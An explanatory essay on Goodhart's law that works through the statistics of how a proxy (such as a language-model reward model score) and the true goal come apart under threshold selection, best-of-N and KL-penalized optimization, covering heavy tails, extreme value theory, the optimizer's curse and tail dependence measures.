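# How proxy and true objectives diverge in the tails under optimization

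## Proxies, selection and extreme values

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with what it measures once people optimize for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart first stated it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. The best-known wording is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives citation counts as one example. Citations partly track the quality of a scientist's work, but a university that hires on citations alone will also hire people who are merely good at collecting them.

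People optimize such stand-ins because the thing they want is often slow, expensive or impossible to measure directly. Call the thing they want the goal, V, and the measurable stand-in the proxy, U. The error X is the difference between the two, so that

U = V + X.

Language model training is one example. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* considers how helpful or factually accurate an answer is. A person has to check each answer carefully to judge this, which isn't feasible for millions of answers. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model's score for an answer is U, the answer's real helpfulness is V, and the error X is positive when the score is too high. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out that some error is always present because the training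 data are limited and the human judges have biases.

The equation is true by definition, because X is whatever is left over, so it has empirical content only when combined with assumptions about X. The most common assumption is that X is independent of the goal, which means a poor answer is as likely as an excellent one to be scored too high by a given amount. The correlation between proxy and goal is then 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal. If the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, the correlation is 0.89. Independence is the natural starting point, although Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models seem to violate it.

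Suppose a language model produces nine answers equally often, one for each combination of quality 0, 1 or 2 with error −1, 0 or +1, and each answer's score is its quality plus its error. If we keep only the answers that score 2 or more, three remain: one of quality 2 with error +1, one of quality 2 with no error, and one of quality 1 with error +1. This selection raises the average quality from 1 to 5/3, but it also raises the average error from 0 to 2/3, so half of the 4/3 increase in average score is error.

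Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on the proxy also selects on the difference between the proxy and the goal. They regard it as the most basic form of the law, and as unavoidable because any inexact measure has some error. They distinguish it from three other variants. In extremal Goodhart, an extreme proxy value occurs under conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the original relationship, as when the wind exceeds the design limits of the instrument measuring it. In causal Goodhart, the person using the measure intervenes and breaks its link to the goal, like a teacher who alters test scores without increasing the pupils' knowledge. In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with different aims exploits the measure, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect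 the bounty on dead ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the regressional variant with normally distributed noise. They note that, in that case, options above a high proxy cutoff still have a higher expected goal value than options in general. With other kinds of error, however, strong selection can leave the goal value no better than it was at the start. Working out when this happens requires defining "strong selection" and classifying errors by how often they are very large.

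### Three models of optimization

All the models start from a base distribution, which is the distribution of options before any optimization. For a language model, this is the distribution of its ordinary answers.

The simplest model, used by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, keeps only the options whose proxy score reaches a cutoff, set so that a fraction α of all options qualify. A smaller α means stronger optimization. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the same model could describe an agent that picks at random among all actions that are good enough.

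Best-of-N draws N options from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest proxy score. With language models, it requires no further training. OpenAI reports that a best-of-64 version of WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions, outperformed the version trained with reinforcement learning.

The remaining model is the one behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, a very popular way of training language models against a reward model. Here the optimizer changes the distribution of answers itself, and pays a price for moving it. It maximizes

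E[U] − β · KL,

where E[U] is the expected proxy score and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base distribution. To compute this divergence, take the logarithm of the ratio between an option's new probability and its old one, and average it over the new distribution. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat, and in practice trainers often adjust it during training to hold the divergence near a target.

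*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to this penalized problem, which is to multiply the base probability of each answer by e^(U/β) and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, one extra point of score makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to its rivals. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. The solution depends on the size of the scores, whereas threshold selection and best-of-N use only their ranking. For example, squaring a set of positive scores would change the penalized solution a great deal without affecting best-of-N.

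KL divergence also provides a common scale for the strength of optimization, and Leo Gao and colleagues used it in their experiments on reward models. Threshold selection that keeps the top fraction α of options makes each remaining option 1/α times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln(1/α). For the top 1%, this is 4.6 nats.

For best-of-N the standard expression is

KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N.

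The KL divergence of the best-of-N distribution from the base distribution can be derived from ranks. Each option has a rank τ from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, defined so that a single draw from the base distribution has a uniformly distributed rank. All N draws fall below τ with probability τ^N, so the rank of the winner, the best of the N draws, has density Nτ^(N−1). The divergence is the average over winners of the logarithm of this density, ln N + (N − 1) ln τ. Since ln τ averages −1/N over winners, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

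For N = 16 this gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats, and for N = 1,000 it gives 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.909 nats. Best-of-16 is milder than keeping only the top sixteenth of options, which takes 2.773 nats, because the best of 16 draws lands in the top sixteenth only about 64% of the time. Since divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of N, reaching a large divergence by sampling takes many samples. According to OpenAI, 10 nats takes around 60,000.

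Beirami and colleagues proved that the expression, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In one of their examples, a model can produce just two outputs, each half the time, and one scores higher. Best-of-N can at most make the better output certain, a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as N increases. The bound is usually much closer for longer answers. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the expression exceeds the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0005 nats for N = 16 and δ of one in a million. The proof assumed that no two answers have the same score, but Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, credit Youssef Mroueh with similar bounds that don't require this assumption.

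### Light and heavy tails

How much error a strong optimizer selects depends on how often large errors occur. The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > x) for large x, and tails are classified by how fast this probability falls as x grows.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential distribution, P(X > x) = e^(−μx) with μ > 0, and light-tailed otherwise. Nair, Wierman and Zwart use this definition in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* and warn that other fields use the terms differently. The normal and exponential distributions are both light-tailed. Human heights are roughly normal, and most American men are within ten inches of the average. Wealth is heavy-tailed, and some people have thousands of times as much as others.

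Equivalently, X is heavy-tailed if the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every positive s. The penalized optimizer weights answers by a factor of this form, e^(U/β), where U is the proxy score and s = 1/β. If U is heavy-tailed, the average weight is therefore infinite however large β is, and the penalized objective has no finite maximum.

Subexponential distributions are a slightly narrower class within the heavy-tailed ones. Add two independent draws from such a distribution. For large x, the probability that the sum exceeds x is about twice the probability that a single draw does. Goldie and Klüppelberg, in *Subexponential Distributions*, explain the physical meaning: the sum is large essentially when the larger of the two draws is large, so one extreme value does nearly all the work. The lognormal distribution, whose logarithm is normal, is an example. Normal variables behave in the opposite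 way, since the likeliest route to a large sum is for both draws to be moderately large. Exponential variables sit on the boundary, where every split of a given sum is equally likely. The point matters because a proxy score is itself a sum, V + X, and the question about an extreme score is which of its two parts made it extreme. (In parts of statistics "subexponential" has almost the reverse meaning, a tail that falls at least exponentially fast.)

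Power-law tails are heavier still. Their tail probability P(X > x) is roughly proportional to x^(−a), where a is the tail index, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. The Pareto distribution is the standard example. With a = 2, doubling x divides the tail probability by four, however large x is. If P(X > x) = x^(−2) for x ≥ 1, a value above 10 occurs on average once in 100 draws, compared with about once in 22,000 for an exponential with rate 1 and less than once in 10²³ for a standard normal.

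Strictly speaking, no reward model has a heavy-tailed score distribution, because a language model with a limited context can produce only finitely many answers, and one of them must have the highest score. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

### The largest of N draws

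Best-of-N returns a maximum, and extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, plays the role for maxima that the central limit theorem plays for averages. It concerns the largest of N independent draws from one distribution, shifted and rescaled as N grows. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum converges to a limit that isn't concentrated at a single point, the limit belongs to one of three families. Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet family. Unbounded tails that fall faster than any power, such as those of the normal and exponential distributions, typically lead to the Gumbel family. Distributions with an upper bound lead to the Weibull family if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks as a power of its distance from the bound.

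For N independent draws from an exponential distribution with rate 1, the probability that all fall below x is (1 − e^(−x))^N, which for large N is close to exp(−N e^(−x)). Substituting x = ln N + z, so that z measures distance from ln N, gives exp(−e^(−z)). This is the Gumbel distribution, which does not depend on N.

The shift also shows how fast the maximum grows. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) defines the typical maximum of N draws as the value that one of them exceeds on average. The table applies this definition to five distributions.

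| Distribution | Tail | Growth of the typical maximum | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 | Limit family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Bounded | Approaches 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | Weibull |
| Standard normal | Light | √(2 ln N) | 3.09 | 4.75 | Gumbel |
| Exponential, rate 1 | Light | ln N | 6.91 | 13.8 | Gumbel |
| Lognormal | Heavy, subexponential | e^√(2 ln N) | 22 | 116 | Gumbel |
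| Power law, a = 2 | Heavy, subexponential | N^(1/a) | 31.6 | 1,000 | Fréchet |

Drawing a thousand times as many samples raises the maximum by about half for a normal distribution, doubles it for an exponential one and multiplies it by more than 30 for a power law. The KL divergence for best-of-N is close to ln N − 1, so the maximum grows roughly as the square root of the divergence for normal tails, linearly for exponential tails and exponentially for power-law tails. As N rises, the maximum of N normal draws varies less between repetitions, while the spread of the power-law maximum grows in proportion to the maximum itself.

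A distribution's limit family does not reliably indicate whether its tail is heavy. The lognormal, for example, is heavy-tailed but has a Gumbel limit, as Goldie and Klüppelberg note. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies the theorem to reward models and pairs light tails with the Gumbel family and heavy tails with the Fréchet, which works for its main examples but not for the lognormal.

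Maxima also approach their limiting distributions so slowly that Majumdar and colleagues describe these distributions as very hard to see in simulations and experiments. The growth formula for the normal maximum, √(2 ln N), is rough at ordinary sample sizes. At N = 1,000, it gives 3.72, while a typical maximum is 3.09. Results about infinite N may therefore be a poor guide to best-of-16.

### Three questions about strong selection

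People who ask whether a proxy "breaks" under optimization may be asking different questions, and the nine answers from the earlier example show how the replies can differ.

Selection can weaken the correlation between the proxy and the goal. Across all nine answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71, but among the three selected it is 0.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang base their analysis on the correlation among the selected options. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation falls to about zero and strong when it turns negative.

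Two of the three top-scoring answers are also among the three of highest quality, twice as many as expected by chance. The tail dependence coefficient, χ, is the limit of this share, here two-thirds, as the selected fraction α shrinks to zero.

In the example, the expected goal rises from 1 to 5/3. Kwa and colleagues study whether it also rises with reward models, which is the question that matters most to someone who has to use the selected answers. A low correlation between score and quality among those answers doesn't settle the question. Even a correlation of zero would mean only that a higher score no longer predicts a better answer within the selected group. The group as a whole could still be far better than the base distribution.

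## Normal distributions: the correlation fades while the goal still rises

When the goal and the error are independent and both normal, the effects of selection can be calculated exactly. Stronger selection on the proxy weakens its correlation with the goal among the selected options, but their average goal value keeps rising.

The weakening is familiar from sport. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, points out that taller people tend to be better at basketball, yet many thousands of American men who are taller than the average NBA player don't play in the league. Likewise, the players with the fastest tennis serves on record were not the best players of their time. Perhaps too much of a useful trait does harm, as when extreme height reduces agility. Lewis thinks such hidden trade-offs are common but doubts that they explain every example, and offers an explanation that doesn't require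 them.

On a scatter plot of two correlated quantities, the points form a rough ellipse. An ellipse has no sharp corner at the top right, so its rightmost point is not its highest. For two normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, a contour line that reaches 3 standard deviations above the mean on each axis is only 2.7 standard deviations up at its rightmost point.

Lewis also explains the pattern by counting people. Suppose wealth is the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent, normal and equally important. For every 10 people more than 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 430 are more than 3 above. Probably none of the 10 is also 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, but about 10 of the 430 are. Someone at +3 in intelligence and +2 in conscientiousness is richer than someone at +4 in intelligence and average in conscientiousness,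 so the richest person is probably not the most intelligent. More intelligent people are still richer on average. Conscientiousness averages zero at every level of intelligence, so people at +4 in intelligence are on average one unit richer than people at +3.

In this example, the unmeasured factor is part of the goal (wealth), whereas in U = V + X the error is part of the proxy. For normal variables the two descriptions are interchangeable, and switching between them shortens the calculation.

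### The correlation within the selected group

Measure the goal in its own standard deviations, so that V has mean 0 and variance 1, and let the error have mean 0 and variance ε². Dividing U by its standard deviation gives a standardized score Z, whose correlation with the goal is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²). The goal can then be written as

V = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) · W,

where W is a standard normal variable independent of Z. The first term is the part of the goal that the score predicts, and the second is the part it misses.

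Now keep only the options with Z ≥ t, where the cutoff t lets through a fraction α. Selection depends on Z alone, so W keeps its variance of 1, while the variance of Z shrinks to some smaller value s². Within the selected group, the variance of V is ρ²s² + 1 − ρ² and its covariance with Z is ρs². The correlation is therefore

ρ_α = ρs / √(ρ²s² + 1 − ρ²).

Psychologists call this effect range restriction. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* gives the example of Austria, where universities select medical students solely by an entrance examination. Every applicant has an examination score, but only the admitted applicants, whose scores are all high, go on to produce results to compare with their scores.

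For a normal score, the average of Z among the selected options is λ = φ(t)/α, where φ is the standard normal density, and the remaining variance is s² = 1 − λ(λ − t). For the top 1%, t is 2.326 and λ is 2.665, which gives s² = 0.097 and s = 0.311. If the base correlation is 0.9, the correlation within the top 1% is

0.9 × 0.311 / √(0.81 × 0.097 + 0.19) = 0.54.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang reached the limiting behaviour by a longer route, approximating a series of integrals. Their theorem for the normal case states that, as α goes to zero,

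ρ_α ~ 1 / (ε √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π)).

The range-restriction formula gives the same result. As the cutoff t rises, the selected scores bunch just above it and their standard deviation s approaches 1/t. The term ρ²s² becomes negligible beside 1 − ρ², so the correlation is approximately ρ/(t√(1 − ρ²)) = 1/(εt). Taking logarithms of the normal tail approximation α ≈ φ(t)/t and solving for t gives the square root in the theorem. Its leading term is √(2 ln(1/α)), so the correlation falls roughly as 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))).

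The correlation decays so slowly that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a "very weak" Goodhart's law. The cutoff must about double to halve the correlation, which means raising α to the fourth power. With a base correlation of 0.9, the correlation is 0.36 in the top millionth and still 0.19 in the top 10⁻²⁴.

The theorem describes a limit and is inaccurate at ordinary strengths of selection. For a base correlation of 0.9, it gives a correlation of 0.91 in the top 1%, where the exact value is 0.54, and 0.44 in the top millionth, where the exact value is 0.36. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb that the correlation remains strong as long as the selected fraction α is larger than about exp(−1/(2ε²)). This allows selecting the top 12% when the base correlation is 0.9, and about one option in 50 billion when it is 0.99. At both thresholds, the exact correlation is still about 0.7.

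### The expected goal

Selection does not depend on W, so W still averages zero in the selected group and the expected goal is ρλ. The table gives the results for a base correlation of 0.9, with goal and error measured in standard deviations of the goal.

| Selected fraction α | Correlation within the group | Expected goal | Expected error | Expected goal with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
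| All options | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.65 | 1.58 | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 0.54 | 2.40 | 0.56 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.47 | 3.03 | 0.71 | 3.37 |
| Top millionth | 0.36 | 4.45 | 1.04 | 4.95 |

The expected goal has no ceiling, since λ grows without limit as α shrinks. The expected error grows in proportion to it, so at every strength of selection the goal makes up 81% of the average proxy score and the error 19%. Optimizing this proxy always gives 90% of the gain that a perfect proxy would give. The same holds for best-of-N. The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so best-of-16 raises the expected goal to 0.9 × 1.77 = 1.59.

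The correlation can fade while the expected goal rises because the two depend on different properties of the scores. The correlation depends on how much the scores in the group vary, relative to the variation in the goal that they don't predict. In the top 1%, the part of the goal that the score predicts has a standard deviation of 0.28, and the part it doesn't predict has one of 0.44. In the top millionth, the first figure falls to 0.17 and the second is still 0.44. The scores there are so similar that they explain little of the remaining variation in the goal. The expected goal depends on how high the scores are, and at any level, one more standard deviation of score adds 0.9 standard deviations to it.

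A reader's comment on *Why the tails come apart* describes a related effect, Berkson's paradox. If you slice off the top right corner of a scatter plot with a diagonal line, the points beyond the line can look negatively correlated even when the full set of points is not. A cutoff on V + X is such a line when the axes are goal and error. Goal and error are independent in the base distribution, but in the top 1% of the example their correlation is −0.75, because an option with a large positive error can clear the cutoff with a lower goal value.

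It is a mistake to judge a proxy by its correlation with the goal within the selected group. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* reports that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to rate an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people it admitted. Many studies, including one on the UKCAT, an admissions test for British medical schools, still report such correlations without correcting for selection. These correlations are typically very low, which makes useful tests look nearly worthless.

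Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, introduced the term "benign" for cases in which the correlation goes to zero while the expected goal still approaches its maximum, which is infinity for a normal goal. They proved that this happens when the goal and error are both normal, including in some cases where the two are correlated. For independent errors, they showed that the expected goal above a high proxy cutoff m grows like m/(1 + ε²). They assume that the goal varies more than the error, but the independent case doesn't require this, because the coefficient 1/(1 + ε²) is positive for any ε. A noisier proxy therefore slows the goal's growth but doesn't stop it. Power-law errors can stop it, so a vanishing correlation isn't enough to distinguish harmless cases from harmful ones.

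When the goal and proxy are jointly normal, a KL-penalized optimizer weights outcomes by e^(U/β), which shifts the whole distribution without changing its shape. The correlation therefore stays at 0.9 however strong the optimization is, while the expected goal rises to 1/β. Threshold selection weakens the correlation because it cuts off part of the distribution.

Some people would not count the normal case as Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* grants that the divergence in the tails is arguably unintuitive, but argues that the name suggests something going unexpectedly wrong, whereas the regressional variant is only the irreducible error of an imperfect proxy. The table supports this view, because the shortfall is predictable from the base correlation and stays at 10% of the possible gain as optimization increases.

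### The optimizer's curse

With normal error, a high score still overestimates the goal. An option that scores 4 standard deviations above average has an expected goal value only 4ρ standard deviations above average, an effect called regression to the mean. Lewis illustrates this with a score of +4 and an expected outcome of +2, and attributes the gap to an R-square of 0.5. Those numbers actually imply a correlation of 0.5, or an R-square of 0.25. With an R-square of 0.5, the expected outcome would be about +2.8.

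*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option tends to be worth less than its estimate. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average for its option. In the paper's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten such options, it averages 1.54.

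Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that the expected overestimate is never negative, whatever the shape of the errors. The proof compares the option with the highest estimate, the winner, to the option that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

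Larger differences between the options weaken the curse, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They considered three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart. The decision maker then picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper put the average disappointment at 0.22, but Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised it to 0.54 after a reader pointed out an error in their simulation. When the options are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07.

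The choice can still be a good one. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse lies in an overly optimistic estimate of what the decision will yield. When three options are equally good, choosing the one with the highest estimate does no harm, and the only mistake is to expect 0.85 from it.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a distribution describing how good such options usually are. In the normal model the prior is the base distribution of the goal, and an option with proxy score u has an expected goal of

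E[V | U = u] = u / (1 + ε²) = ρ²u.

With a base correlation of 0.9, this means multiplying the score by 0.81. The winning score in best-of-16 averages 1.96, so the expected goal is 0.81 × 1.96 = 1.59, as found above. The winner needs no further correction for having won. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proves that selecting on the estimates doesn't change the Bayesian answer, because that answer already takes the estimate into account.

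The correction is only as accurate as the distributions it uses, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker would get them. Sampling from the base distribution shows how much the scores vary, but someone has to measure the goal itself for at least some of the options to learn how much of that variation is error.

When every option has the same error variance, shrinkage multiplies all the scores by the same positive number. This changes the estimates but not their order, so the optimizer makes the same choice. Lewis also concludes that the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, because although some other option is probably better, nobody knows which one.

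When options have different error variances, the one with the highest raw score may not be the best choice. Suppose one option scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and another scores 4 with an error variance of 1. Their expected goal values are 3/1.25 = 2.4 and 4/2 = 2.0, so the option with the higher raw score is worse on average. Ranking by the shrunken scores avoids this mistake.

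## Tail dependence: how often the extremes of proxy and goal coincide

The correlation and the expected goal value both depend on the scales used to measure the proxy and the goal. A simpler question, which depends only on ranks, is how many of the options in the top 1% by proxy score are also in the top 1% by goal value. Statisticians who study floods, air pollution and stock market crashes ask the same question about pairs of extreme events and have standard measures for answering it.

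### Copulas and the coefficient χ

A copula describes how two quantities depend on each other once ranks replace their values. Give every option a proxy rank and a goal rank, each running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The copula C(p, q) is the probability that an option's proxy rank is at most p and its goal rank at most q. Sklar's theorem, which Malevergne and Sornette (2002), in *Tail Dependence of Factor Models*, use as their starting point, states that

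F(u, v) = C(F_U(u), F_V(v)),

where F is the joint distribution function of proxy and goal, and F_U and F_V are their separate distribution functions. Any joint distribution therefore splits into two individual distributions and a copula. An increasing transformation of either quantity, such as taking logarithms, leaves the copula unchanged. Kwa and colleagues note that developers can sometimes rescale a heavy-tailed reward to make it light-tailed, and this too leaves the copula as it was.

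Write χ_α for the share of options in the top fraction α by proxy that are also in the top fraction α by goal. In terms of the copula,

χ_α = (2α − 1 + C(1 − α, 1 − α)) / α.

The tail dependence coefficient χ is the limit of this share as α goes to zero. If proxy and goal are independent, C(p, q) = pq and the formula gives χ_α = α, so χ = 0. Statisticians call two variables asymptotically dependent if χ is positive and asymptotically independent if it is zero. The second name is misleading because variables with χ = 0 can still be strongly related at every level observed in practice.

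### Normal variables

*Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (Sibuya, 1960) found that two jointly normal variables have χ = 0 whenever their correlation is below 1, as *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (de Carvalho and Ramos, 2012) recounts. So even if a proxy and goal are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.99, the options that score highest on the proxy include almost none of the very best ones once the cutoff for both is high enough.

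The overlap falls toward zero slowly as the cutoff gets stricter. With a correlation of 0.9, 69% of the top tenth by proxy are also in the top tenth by goal. The share is 54% for the top 1%, 44% for the top 0.1% and 26% for the top millionth. If proxy and goal were independent, the last share would be one in a million.

An expansion in Malevergne and Sornette, in *Investigating Extreme Dependences*, gives the rate. For standard normal variables, the probability that both exceed a high cutoff t is proportional to e^(−t²/(1+ρ))/t², while the probability α that one of them does is roughly proportional to e^(−t²/2)/t. Apart from powers of t, the joint probability is therefore α^(2/(1+ρ)). Dividing by α gives

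χ_α ≈ α^((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)), up to a slowly changing factor.

For ρ = 0.9 the exponent is 1/19, so under the power alone, α would have to shrink by a factor of about 524,000 to halve the overlap. The slowly changing factor makes the overlap fall faster, and the exact overlap roughly halves between the top 1% and the top millionth, as α shrinks by a factor of 10,000.

Since χ is zero for every correlation below 1, it can't distinguish a good normal proxy from a poor one. Ledford and Tawn introduced a finer measure in *Statistics for near independence in multivariate extreme values* (1996). They assumed that both variables are in their top fraction α with probability α^(1/η), again up to a slowly changing factor. The coefficient η lies between 0 and 1. Independent variables have η = 1/2, because their joint probability is α², and normal variables have η = (1 + ρ)/2.

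Coles, Heffernan and Tawn (1999), in *Dependence Measures for Extreme Value Analyses*, put this information on a scale that resembles a correlation:

χ̄ = lim 2 ln α / ln P(both in the top α) − 1 = 2η − 1.

For normal variables χ̄ equals ρ, which de Carvalho and Ramos recommend as a benchmark for other cases. A value of zero corresponds to independence in the extremes, and a negative value to extremes that coincide less often than they would under independence. If χ is positive, then η and χ̄ are both 1. *Modeling spatial extremes using normal mean-variance mixtures* (2021) points out that η can also be 1 when χ is zero, although several accounts assume otherwise. This happens if the overlap shrinks to zero more slowly than any power of α, for example like 1/ln(1/α).

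### The Student-t copula

Two variables with the same correlation as the normal pair can have a large χ if they follow a joint Student-t distribution. Each pair from this distribution consists of two correlated normal values divided by the same random positive number. When the divisor is close to zero, both values become extreme. The number of degrees of freedom, ν, controls how often this happens and is also the tail index of each variable.

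The tail dependence coefficient of this distribution, which Malevergne and Sornette take from earlier work by Embrechts and colleagues, is

χ = 2 · P(T > √((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where T has a Student-t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ρ = 0.9 and ν = 4, the square root is 0.513 and T exceeds it with probability 0.315, so χ = 0.63. However strong the selection, about 63% of the top-scoring options remain among the best.

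This coefficient depends only on the copula, so it stays at 0.63 after each variable is separately transformed to be normal. Two proxies can therefore have the same normal distributions of scores and goal values, even though χ is 0 for one and 0.63 for the other. The two can't be told apart from the tail of the scores alone. Real data show both patterns. *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014) finds signs of asymptotic dependence between the stock returns of JP Morgan and Citibank, while de Carvalho and Ramos write that asymptotic independence often occurs in practice.

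The correlation within the selected group doesn't vanish for the Student-t pair either. Its limit is ρ/√(ρ² + (ν − 1)(1 − ρ²)), which is 0.77 in this example. (The formula in *Investigating Extreme Dependences* contains an extra factor of √((ν − 2)/ν) and would give 0.82.)

### A goal plus an independent error

In the joint Student-t distribution, the shared divisor makes the error U − V large when the goal V is large. In the standard model U = V + X, however, the error X is independent of the goal. In finance this is called a factor model, where a stock's return is a multiple of the market's return plus noise specific to that stock. Malevergne and Sornette asked how often a stock has an extreme return when the market does, which is the same calculation with the market as the goal and the stock as the proxy.

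Suppose the goal and the error both have power-law tails, P(V > x) ≈ C_V x^(−a) and P(X > x) ≈ C_X x^(−a), with the same tail index a. Power laws are subexponential, so a very large sum almost always comes from one very large part, and

P(U > x) ≈ (C_V + C_X) x^(−a).

Of the options beyond a high proxy cutoff, a share C_V/(C_V + C_X) got there through an extreme goal value and the rest through an extreme error. Options with an extreme goal value also clear the goal's own cutoff for the top fraction α. That cutoff is lower than the proxy's, because the proxy has the larger tail. Options with an extreme error have ordinary goal values and almost never clear it. Therefore

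χ = C_V / (C_V + C_X),

the goal's share of the combined tail. If the error has the same shape as the goal but half its scale, C_X/C_V is (1/2)^a. This gives χ = 0.8 for a = 2 and 0.94 for a = 4.

When the tail indices differ, the heavier tail accounts for nearly all extreme scores. If the goal has the heavier tail, χ = 1, and if the error does, χ = 0. (A sentence in the 2002 paper reverses these two results, but its general formula agrees with them.)

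If the goal and error are independent Student-t variables with 4 degrees of freedom, scaled so that the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, then the proxy and goal have χ = 0.95. The jointly Student-t pair with the same correlation and tail index had χ = 0.63. Correlation and tail index therefore don't fully determine the overlap, which also depends on whether large errors coincide with large goal values.

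Malevergne and Sornette noticed a paradox in this result. With a correlation of 0.9, raising the degrees of freedom from 4 to 10 raises χ from 0.95 to 0.999, and χ approaches 1 as the degrees of freedom go to infinity. But a Student-t distribution with very many degrees of freedom is almost normal, and normal variables have χ = 0. The results differ because the limit of infinite degrees of freedom doesn't commute with the limit of extreme thresholds that defines χ. The tail eventually becomes a power law even if the distribution is nearly normal over its ordinary range, and χ describes only what happens after that point. An optimizer may be unable to select hard enough on a proxy to reach it.

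An exponential goal is a counterexample to their further claim that χ is zero whenever the goal's tail falls faster than every power law, whatever the noise. Let the goal be exponential with rate 1 and the error normal with variance s². Adding the error multiplies the goal's tail probability by e^(s²/2), so the proxy's cutoff is a fixed distance, s²/2, above the goal's cutoff at every level of selection. This gives χ = 2Φ(−s/2), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, χ is 0.81. For a normal goal, χ is zero if the error is normal but 1/2 if the error is always exactly +1 or −1.

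### Why χ doesn't settle whether optimization helps

A value of χ = 0 means that the top-scoring options are almost never among the very best. They may be nearly as good as the best, or no better than average. If the goal and error are both normal, χ = 0 is harmless because the expected goal keeps rising. If the goal is normal and an independent error has a power-law tail, χ is also 0, but the expected goal eventually falls back to its average in the base distribution.

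The finer measure χ̄ doesn't reliably distinguish proxies that keep raising the goal under stronger selection from those that stop. Suppose a proxy is the sum of a goal with tail index 6 and an independent error with tail index 4. The proxy's cutoff u for the top fraction α is roughly α^(−1/4), and the goal alone exceeds u with probability u^(−6), or α^(3/2). This is the most likely way for both proxy and goal to be extreme, since separate extremes in the goal and the error have probability α². So η = 2/3 and χ̄ = 1/3. A normal proxy whose correlation with the goal is 1/3 has the same η and χ̄. In the normal case, the average goal in the top millionth is 1.65 standard deviations above the base average, and it keeps rising as selection strengthens. In the power-law case, the average goal falls back to the base average, because a growing share of the selected options score highly through error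 and have ordinary goal values.

The expected goal can also rise in step with the proxy while χ is zero. In Lewis's example, the goal was wealth, and the proxy, intelligence, was one of its two ingredients. Suppose the other ingredient is luck, which is independent of intelligence and zero on average, and both have power-law tails, with luck's the heavier. The richest people are then nearly all lucky and rarely among the most intelligent, so χ = 0. Yet each extra unit of intelligence adds a full unit of expected wealth, as in the original example. Malevergne and Sornette show that if both ingredients have finite variance, the correlation between intelligence and wealth among the most intelligent goes to 1 as the cutoff for intelligence rises. They had hoped to prove that this correlation vanishes whenever χ does, but this example refuted it.

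A positive χ does not guarantee that selecting on the proxy improves the goal. Under the Student-t distribution, χ is positive for every correlation above −1. With 4 degrees of freedom and a correlation of zero, χ is 0.08, because a small shared divisor makes both variables extreme, whatever their signs. At zero correlation, the goal is as likely to be extremely bad as extremely good, so selecting on the proxy leaves the goal's average unchanged. With a correlation of −0.5, χ is still 0.01, but the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection on the proxy gets stronger.

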